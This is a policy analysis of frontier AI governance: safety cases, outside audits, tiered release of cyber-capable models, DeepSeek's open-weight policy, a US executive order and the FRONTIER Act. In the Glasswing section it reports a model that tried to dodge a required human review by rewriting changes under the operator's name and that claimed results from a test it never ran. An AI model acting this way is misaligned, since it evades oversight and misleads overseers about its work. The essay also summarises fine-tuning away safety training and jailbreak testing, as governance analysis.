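The most serious objection is that there is no agreed method for proving that a frontier model is safe. Aircraft engineers can't test for a failure that occurs once in a billion flight-hours, so they calculate its probability from the parts. If three independent systems each fail once in a thousand hours, all three fail together in about one hour in a billion. This calculation doesn't work for a language model, which has no parts with known failure rates. Copies of a model aren't independent either, because they are likely to make the same mistakes, so twelve hundred agents supervising one another would provide far less protection than twelve hundred independent checks.

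ARI makes a more modest argument for safety cases, which is that developers have to give evidence for specific claims and state their assumptions and remaining uncertainties. The worked example supports this, because once the developer had written down the calculation, a reviewer could see that the result depended on whether the two layers failed together. A safety case is more useful for finding such mistakes than for certifying that none remain. ARI considers safety cases necessary but insufficient, since they cannot govern capabilities that spread through research or through rivals who copy a model's behaviour from its answers.

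The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after thirty years of service, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A developer that has already announced a launch date would be under pressure to treat its safety case the same way. OpenAI's dissent reports are a sensible precaution, but the people writing them would still work for the company.

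David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left the company, compares AI laboratories with nuclear plants and busy airports. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he wants "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one human error does not lead to disaster. The comparison is more useful as a guide to how laboratories should work than as a reason to expect nuclear-style failure probabilities, because a laboratory can add a second check long before anyone can calculate its failure rate.

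Another objection is that developers pay their auditors. The accord lets each company choose its own auditor, so one who reports too many problems may lose the next contract. National Law Review replies that banks, public companies and manufacturers already rely on independent audits. But financial auditors work to common standards under a regulator, and AI auditors have neither. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, as thezvi reports, but a body run by developers would set the rules for its own founders.

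Public funding would be a better remedy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that research centres under contract to the Defense Department assess the standards the government uses to test models' cyber capabilities. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for income. The proposal concerns a classified capability test, but such centres could review safety cases too. The federation also objects to letting the same body set a standard and judge whether a model meets it. That objection applies equally to a developer reviewing its own safety case.

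Even an independent auditor can judge only the evidence it sees. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, after Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. thezvi reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had proposed a broad survey but will instead study misbehaviour in one large training run.

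thezvi concludes that this falls well short of Altman's pledge, and notes that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. OpenAI says it has to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. That concern is real, but it only justifies keeping evidence from the public. Government inspectors could examine it under the same kind of confidentiality that already applies at nuclear sites.

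Finally, critics can object to the delay. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and many other tasks waited while engineers moved them to more secure systems. Help Net Security reports that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. This is a good argument for making safety cases compulsory, because each developer loses less ground to its competitors when they must all follow the same rule.

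A slower review would be harder to fit between releases. Certifying a new airliner takes years, while OpenAI was preparing to replace GPT-6 Astra within weeks of releasing it. When nuclear operators modify a plant, they review the modification and whatever it affects instead of starting again. AI developers could similarly reuse the unchanged parts of a safety case, such as the security of their servers. Alignment evidence is harder to reuse. GPT-6.1 Astra was only an update, but it was less honest than the model it was meant to replace.

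## Restricted release: how developers decide who may use a model

A developer that can't show that a model is safe to release to everyone may still be able to show that it is safe to release to some people. The hypothetical safety case for a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, for example, covered only 200 vetted security firms. This approach, called *tiered access*, gives users different capabilities or safeguards according to who they are and what they need. It works only while the developer controls access to the model, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

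### From internal use to open weights

A developer can open a model to larger and larger groups, and it gives up some control each time.

| Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | All use, if it keeps good logs | Everything, including the model itself |
| Trusted partners | Use by organisations it knows | The safeguards, and any partner's access |
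| Verified users | Use by people whose identity it has checked | The same, across many more accounts |
| The public, through a filtered service | Requests and answers, often without knowing who is behind an account | The filters, and any account it catches misusing the model |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Nothing that happens on other people's computers | Only future versions |

Wider access can come with closer monitoring. When Anthropic opened its strongest class of model to the public in June 2026, it required every user to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic said it needed the data to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms. Its earlier models let paying customers opt out of retention, which companies in regulated industries often need to do.

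Developers lose most of their control over a model at the last step, open release. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing power. Other researchers did something similar to a closed model through its developer's customisation service, but there the developer can notice the attempt and cut off the customer. Modified copies of an open model also circulate and get modified again, so the developer's original safety tests reveal little about the versions people end up using.

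For open-weight models, capability-based and safety-based criteria lead to nearly the same decision. If anyone can remove the safeguards with little effort, the residual risk is close to the inherent risk, and the developer can lower it only by making the model less capable or waiting until potential targets have better defences.

### Project Glasswing and the defenders' head start

Anthropic chose the second row of the table for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides the company, including Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

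The project's reasoning depends on many people using the same software. A flaw in a popular program endangers all its users, and one patch can protect them all, so a few dozen well-chosen organisations can reduce the risk for many people. Whichever side first gets a better tool for finding flaws, attackers or defenders, has an advantage until the other catches up.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations were joining the project, bringing the total to roughly 200. They had to meet the company's security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners included water, power and healthcare organisations. The Financial Times reported that Samsung, the payment-messaging network Swift and NATO were among them, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic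 Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*.

The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within weeks. The whole industry discloses just over 48,000 vulnerabilities of all severities a year, according to Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). The partners' findings therefore equalled about a fifth of a year's disclosures, and people had to check and fix all of them. Anthropic now considers verifying, disclosing and patching flaws to be the bottleneck. A head start does little good if the flaws that partners find remain unpatched.

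### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model, and shortly afterwards a US export control directive suspended access to both. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a request triggers one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted and went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers through Glasswing.

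Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a rule based only on capability would have to treat them alike, while a safety-based rule can allow one and restrict the other. Business Standard's *Claude Fable 5 explained* reports that in Anthropic's own cyber tests, the Mythos models often completed attacks, while filters suppressed nearly all of Fable's.

A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards good enough to give the public Mythos-level cyber capabilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Fable's release is consistent with this because it did not give the public those capabilities. Anthropic had said it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise. It gave up some precision to release Fable, so the filters block many legitimate security requests along with the malicious ones.

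Anthropic says the filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. If a million sessions included 100 by attackers, and the filters triggered in 5% of the million and caught all 100, then 49,900 of the 50,000 sessions that fell back to the weaker model would belong to people who meant no harm. Most users would rarely notice the filters, but security engineers would trigger them more often because they ask about security all day. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said in IBM's *Anthropic launches most powerful AI model yet, with new safety guardrails* that the safeguards affected a brief test in which he asked Fable for a rigorous security audit. IBM has another way to get the model because it is a Glasswing partner.

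Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses the safeguards for almost any request. This is reassuring about universal jailbreaks, but it is weaker evidence about methods that work only for certain requests, and an attacker may need only one of those.

Restricting who may use a model also does nothing to correct the model's behavior. iTnews, citing Anthropic's safety documentation, reports that the model once tried to rewrite its code changes under the human operator's name to avoid a required second review, and that the model also reported a security finding from a test it had never run. Glasswing partners use this model on some of the world's most important software, with fewer filters than apply to public users.

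### OpenAI's version

*Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access worldwide, adds India and 14 other countries* (Arora, 2026) reports that by early June OpenAI was already offering a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to partners for testing. In September, OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to widen access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

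A strict capability-based rule would have barred any public release of Astra, which was rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI restricted only the model's cyber features, so the public could still use it for other work.

### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a model limits access to its capabilities only until someone else releases an equally capable model without the restrictions. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks and warns against applying that figure to other abilities.

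The warning matters because a regulator might apply the cyber figure to biology, where progress depends on different data and skills. Even within cybersecurity, an average lag doesn't reliably predict the lag for any one release. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which reportedly matched and sometimes beat the most advanced American systems (GZERO Media, *Open vs. closed*, 2026). That comparison covered general performance, so it doesn't show that Kimi K3 could attack a network as well as Mythos.

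Rivals can catch up through their own research or by copying an existing model. In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on large numbers of another model's answers, and the copy can pick up abilities without the filters around the original. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of doing this to American models. Moonshot denied it, and several AI researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible. *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (Jacobs) reports that Fable has a filter for suspected distillation, which also redirects requests to Opus 4.8. If the filters work, someone trying to copy Fable's cyber skills would collect mostly the weaker model's answers.

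The earlier example shows what a few months are worth. With twenty attempts a year, vetting that keeps out nine in ten attackers holds successful attacks to 0.28 a year, and the rate rises to 1.00 once an equally capable model is available without safeguards. Over the first year, the expected number of successful attacks is

*with a four-month lag: (4/12 × 0.28) + (8/12 × 1.00) = 0.76*

*with a seven-month lag: (7/12 × 0.28) + (5/12 × 1.00) = 0.58*

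Now suppose the lag is only four months, but defenders use it to patch so many flaws that attackers with a model's help succeed 2% of the time instead of 5%. The rate after the lag falls from 1.00 to 0.40:

*(4/12 × 0.28) + (8/12 × 0.40) = 0.36*

In this example, four months of effective patching does more good than seven months of restriction without patching, and the benefit continues after the first year. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why Anthropic was right to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. The same argument is harder to make for biological weapons, because no patch protects everyone within a few months.

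### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

The value of any restriction therefore depends partly on the companies that publish their models' weights. One of the best known, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, announced its conditions for publishing weights on 3 December 2026. Its "Summary of DeepSeek's AI Systemic Risk Management Policy" (title translated from the Chinese given in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*) covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek assesses a model separately in each area and assigns it to one of three levels.

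| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish them |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against the company's red lines, strict mitigation, tests without guardrails and explicit approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
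| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek documents a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and its red lines |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Inc. Russia reports that an internal ethics committee gives approval at L2, and that if DeepSeek can't show the required margin at L3, it may delay the model, substitute another version or limit specific abilities.

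Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API does not cover publishing its weights. DeepSeek plans to test models it is considering releasing for download with its online service's protections switched off. This is the right test, since people who run the model themselves won't have those protections. The company has not announced that it will withhold any particular model.

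DeepSeek's policy combines the capability and safety criteria much as OpenAI's does, but it measures capability against other companies' models, the post-AI baseline from the dispute over marginal risk. If a rival publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model can be just as dangerous as the rival's and still fall only into L2, or into L1 if it is slightly weaker. A model can also drop from L3 to L2 without changing, because the frontier has moved while DeepSeek was preparing the release.

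L3 may rarely apply to a company that usually trails the leading developers. If the "global frontier" includes restricted models such as Mythos 5, DeepSeek could publish a model far more capable than any other available to the public, and that model would still be at L2. The committee might refuse the release, but the policy's toughest condition would not apply.

Outsiders will also struggle to check DeepSeek's decisions, because the company documents the safety margin internally. According to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Most Western red lines have a similar basis.

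The policy is still a considerable change. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the documentation for V3.2, which DeepSeek published in December 2025, mentioned no pre-release safety tests. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, since a source had told the South China Morning Post that the company tested earlier models internally (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, 2025). Few Chinese developers published such results. The Bulgarian article cites an October 2026 analysis that found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

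Alibaba and Tencent have instead released models with reduced offensive cyber ability. This suits open-weight models better than adding filters, because it is harder to give a model an ability it never had than to remove a filter. But it may also make the models less useful to defenders, who use many of the same skills.

### Who is left out, and who decides

One objection to restricted release is that it helps large organisations first. Boehm argues that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle", and that defenders can match attackers' speed only when everyone can examine their own code and systems. Anthropic largely agrees, since it expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools. Of the fourteen countries Arora lists as having new access, only India isn't wealthy.

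Anthropic's best reply is that its partners' patches reach people who never use the model. A small hospital benefits when the maker of its operating system fixes a flaw. But this applies only to shared software. Microsoft won't find a mistake in how the hospital set up its own network, and an attacker with a capable model might. The hospital can use Fable or Claude Security, a scanning product that runs on Anthropic's public models. These help, but they are weaker than the tool the largest banks have.

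Toh and Jain want to keep frontier weights closed, but they accept that open weights allow reproducible research and independent audits. Under a partner programme, independent researchers instead depend on access that the developer can refuse or end, and those whose findings embarrass the company have reason to worry about their next application. Toh and Jain would require that auditors and red-teamers have access to all but the least capable systems. Anthropic has promised to prioritise safety testers as Glasswing grows, but it would still choose which testers get access.

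One of Fable's safeguards makes this problem worse. According to iTnews, the model becomes less useful when it detects someone trying to build a competing frontier model and, unlike the other filters, does so without notifying the user. An academic team that triggered the safeguard by mistake could publish misleading results about what the model can do. The measure may slow reckless competitors, but it also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell how much each purpose influenced the design.

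The strongest objection to private gatekeepers is that one developer should not decide alone who may use a model, as Americans for Responsible Innovation argued over Mythos. More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, made a related point when they urged the US government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. They warned that restrictions could weaken competition and create a small number of single points of failure. Microsoft and Nvidia profit when customers run open models on their cloud services and chips, but the warning is reasonable. If a few developers control access to the best defensive tools, an outage or a change of policy at one of them could affect thousands of defenders at once.

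Defenders of restriction can answer that open publication is also a unilateral decision, and an irreversible one. A developer that restricts a model too tightly can admit more users later, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, but it can't take back weights it published too early. This is a good argument for starting with narrow access, but a weaker one for keeping access narrow once equally capable open models exist, because by then the restriction mainly affects people who follow the rules.

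Toh and Jain would take the decision away from developers. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assign each system to one of three access tiers according to its capability, autonomy, field of use and demonstrated safety. If these criteria pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply, and weights in the top tier would stay closed. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, would instead allow the release of more capable models when their developers had demonstrated safety. Until someone finds safeguards that survive modification, however, developers of the most capable models could demonstrate little safety, which makes this approach less flexible than it sounds. An independent body would also have to work quickly, because an open model could catch up with a restricted one during a six-month review.

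## Government review before release in the United States

The federal government took on part of this role on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, officials can test a model's hacking ability before its developer shares it with outside partners, and can help choose those partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order gives nobody the power to stop a release. But later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request. Critics on the left and right have since said the arrangement is effectively a licensing system.

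### What the order says

The review procedure takes up less than a page of the order's official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has five steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a *covered frontier model*.
2. Officials measure the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with a classified benchmark.
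3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether the model crosses a threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.

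In a final clause, Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore decline at any step. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that he could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway, because the order cites no statute that would support it.

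The threshold is capability-based but counts only hacking ability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is not covered if it is mediocre at hacking. The order doesn't mention filters or refusal training, so a developer's safeguards apparently don't affect the designation. A model's tendency to ignore instructions apparently doesn't affect it either. The order also doesn't describe what a developer must show for a covered model to be considered fit for public release.

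The 30 days also cover only the wait until trusted partners get the model, not the wait until public release, according to Just Security. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long the partner stage can last, or say when everyone else may have access. If a developer handed over a model on 1 September, partners could have it on 1 October, but the public might get it a week or a year after that. Just Security warns that the government and a few developers could keep a model within a favoured group indefinitely.

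A classified benchmark prevents developers from tuning their models to the test, and the NSA may hold data on software flaws that no company has, which would let it find abilities that ordinary testers miss. But a company can't easily predict whether its next model will be covered, and outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally. Doc McConnell, a former official at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, argues in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* that classified tests, nondisclosure rules and early-access pilots will delay defenders' access to models they could use now.

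The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps. The process could miss dangerous models if a major developer does not take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about several companies' models in federal systems would also give hackers a tempting target.

Other parts of the order deal with defence, including the shortage of people to verify and patch flaws, a problem Anthropic's partners had encountered. Officials had 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. The Treasury leads work on the clearinghouse, but the Congressional Research Service found that it had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals,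 community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Private partner programmes tend to leave out these organisations.

### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had shown officials the models' capabilities beforehand and was limiting the preview at their request. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the wider release, and OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

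The 13-day delay was short, but the order doesn't provide for a delay of this kind. Under the order, officials can have a model for up to a month before partners get it. In this case, partners got the model immediately and the public had to wait. Agencies also still had five weeks to finish designing the framework, so OpenAI was complying with a request rather than a published rule.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes OpenAI agreed because it had seen the Commerce Department use export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline two weeks earlier. This is plausible but unproven. OpenAI may have shared the officials' concerns, or wanted good relations with a government that was also its customer.

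In July, CNBC reported that officials had gone further and were now dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. The partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak reportedly needed government approval. The White House replied that participation was voluntary and that it did not approve releases.

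Both accounts could be partly right. A company might join freely and later find that officials can veto its partners, especially since the order already gives them a role in choosing partners. The consequences of refusing matter more, and here the evidence favours the critics. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Such a statement from a senior official gives companies good reason to treat the government's requests as mandatory.

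### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around their 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would meet the next day to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) adds that the White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it.

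The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, and by then Conner (2026) was asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. It apparently remains unpublished. Any limit on sharing would matter particularly to Britain, because its AI Security Institute relies on developers for early access.

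The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret don't apply to the rest of the framework. Without revealing any test questions, the government could publish how a company applies, how long each stage may last, what makes a partner trustworthy and how to contest a designation.

### Licensing in all but name?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, describes a much narrower process than the critics do. In a post that Federal News Network quotes, he wrote that the framework should apply only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to "incremental version numbers of existing models". He called cutting the proposed review from 90 days to 30 a "game changer", because developers could complete the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a release. He added that the 30 days include weekends, since "every day counts" in the AI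 race.

Sacks is right that a review need not delay a release. A 30-day government review that runs alongside a developer's own testing adds no time if the developer has a month of testing left, and at most ten days if it has 20 days left. But this counts only the first stage. Less than four weeks after Trump signed the order, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 publicly and had to wait. The model's name also suggests an incremental version of an existing model. It may still have been a large advance in hacking ability, but without a public threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it met Sacks's description.

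Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies according to their spending, had predicted this kind of outcome when Trump signed the order. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, he called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main objection was that nobody knows the requirements. Even the administration, he wrote, did not seem to know what safety practices would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

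The order does not specify a test that a model must pass to leave review. A capability threshold can identify a model that deserves attention, but once a model has crossed it, further capability tests can only confirm that the model is dangerous. To decide whether it can be released, officials need a safety-based criterion, such as how well the filters must resist attack or how much risk may remain. Without one, they have to rely on personal judgement, and a developer cannot know which improvement would persuade them to approve the release.

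The Center for American Progress is more worried about abuse. Its article, which Conner also wrote, accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it argues that a secret process lets a president reward friends and punish enemies. Officials could, for example, accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The article offers no evidence that either has happened. It proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

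The Cato Institute makes a similar criticism from the opposite political direction. It objects that the executive branch can act without meeting any threshold, publishing its reasons or offering an appeal, so citizens must take its word that a model is dangerous. Cato also argues that much of what people do with AI is speech protected by the First Amendment, and fears that a future administration could penalise a company whose model it considers "too woke" or a source of misinformation.

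Cato's claim that companies cannot turn to the courts is overstated. Anthropic and the administration are already in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. A judge can strike down an unlawful order, but an informal request is much harder to challenge because a company that has agreed to delay its own launch has little to sue over.

The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned with the quality of the evidence, and wants contracted research centres to assess the government's cyber tests. It objects to one body both setting a standard and judging models against it. That objection applies closely to the NSA, which helps design the benchmark and whose director decides which models cross the threshold. The government is also a customer. The Congressional Research Service reports that, three days after signing the order, Trump told national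 security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. An agency that wants to use a model may be tempted to keep it from others for longer, or to clear it too quickly.

Companies do not legally need permission to release a model, so the review process is not a licensing system in law. For OpenAI in June, however, it worked much like one, and in one respect it was worse, since applicants for an ordinary licence can read the requirements and appeal a refusal. The public record of how review works still consists mainly of one 13-day delay and accounts from anonymous sources, which is too little to show that officials now approve every major release.

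### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, two weeks after GPT-5.6 reached the public, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order gives the government no such power. Like the state laws, the bill uses a training threshold of 10^26 operations.

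The bill uses the same threshold for catastrophic risk as New York and Illinois, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A risk counts only if the model would contribute to the harm by helping to make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

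The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the limits on this power. The Secretary could issue a 45-day order on a preliminary finding, but would normally first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need written findings and expire after 90 days, and renewing it would require a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

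The Secretary's power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the disaster itself need not be. A model that people can already use might qualify if it has a material chance of contributing to a deadly attack next year. A court could read the definition more strictly, but on its face it would let the Secretary act before anyone had begun an attack.

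An emergency order could also apply only while certain safeguards are absent. For instance, the Secretary could forbid a company from offering a model without cyber filters, or to users whose identity it has not checked. The Secretary would have to state in each order what would end it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The company would then know what it had to do, whereas OpenAI apparently did not know this in June.

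For the largest developers, the bill adds a continuing safety-based test. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent evaluator licensed by the government. The evaluator would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the probability and size of both into account. In a simplified form, the test is

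*expected benefit > probability of catastrophe × loss if it happens*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. A 1% chance of catastrophe gives an expected loss of $5 billion, so the model passes. At 5% the expected loss is $25 billion, and it fails. If the next model brings $40 billion in benefits, it can pass with the same 5% risk.

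The standard's appeal is that, unlike the state laws, it makes probability central to the decision. But it tolerates more danger as models become more useful, unlike a fixed limit such as those in aviation, and the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. Evaluators would also have to estimate probabilities that nobody can yet estimate reliably. If a model failed the test, the evaluator would recommend corrections, and it would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours only if the failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

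The bill would improve on some of the state rules it replaces. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while California does so only if someone is hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would therefore presumably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face. But like the state laws, the bill's stricter tiers exempt a laboratory with little revenue, however much it spends. The emergency powers would still cover such a laboratory.

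### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft uses the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act and also requires an imminent risk. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model.

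| | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Score on a classified benchmark | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Dangers that count | Cyber capability | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes by a model, loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
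| Who decides | NSA director | Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Power to stop a release | None | Yes | Yes |
| State laws on frontier AI | Unaffected | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overridden on much the same subjects |

Both bills would use independent evaluators who report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Developers would also have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

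The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports criticism that the figures set a high bar and that the company would be writing its own rules. The second criticism is fair, but for cyberattacks the bar is lower than it looks. NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread through business networks worldwide, is commonly estimated to have caused around $10 billion in damage, ten times the limit. Proving that such a risk is imminent would probably be harder than showing that the damage could exceed the limit. The earlier calculation favoured restricting a model on even a small chance of catastrophe, but a judge might want far stronger evidence before shutting down a company's main product.

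Requiring the government to go to a judge first protects companies from the vindictive officials that Cato and the Center for American Progress warn about, but it takes time. Courts can issue temporary orders within days in an emergency, but a judge would have to weigh technical evidence that the developer knows much better than the government does. Under the FRONTIER Act, a mistake would instead harm the company, whose model could be offline for up to 45 days before the Secretary has made a full finding. When a developer is about to publish a model's weights, it is clearly better for the government to act before going to court, since no court can recall the weights afterwards. The case for asking a judge first is stronger when a model runs only on the developer's servers and the developer can withdraw it at any time.

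CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. One clause clearly serves the company's interests. It would bar every other federal agency or official from suspending a model, and Anthropic had lost access to its best models for nearly three weeks in June. The FRONTIER Act's equivalent clause is narrower. It makes emergency orders the only way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds.

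Neither proposal appears to require government testing or approval before a release, so the review under Trump's order would remain voluntary. Officials could still make informal requests under either proposal, although a company could refuse more safely if the law limited how the government could respond.

### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act has not passed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce the Act.

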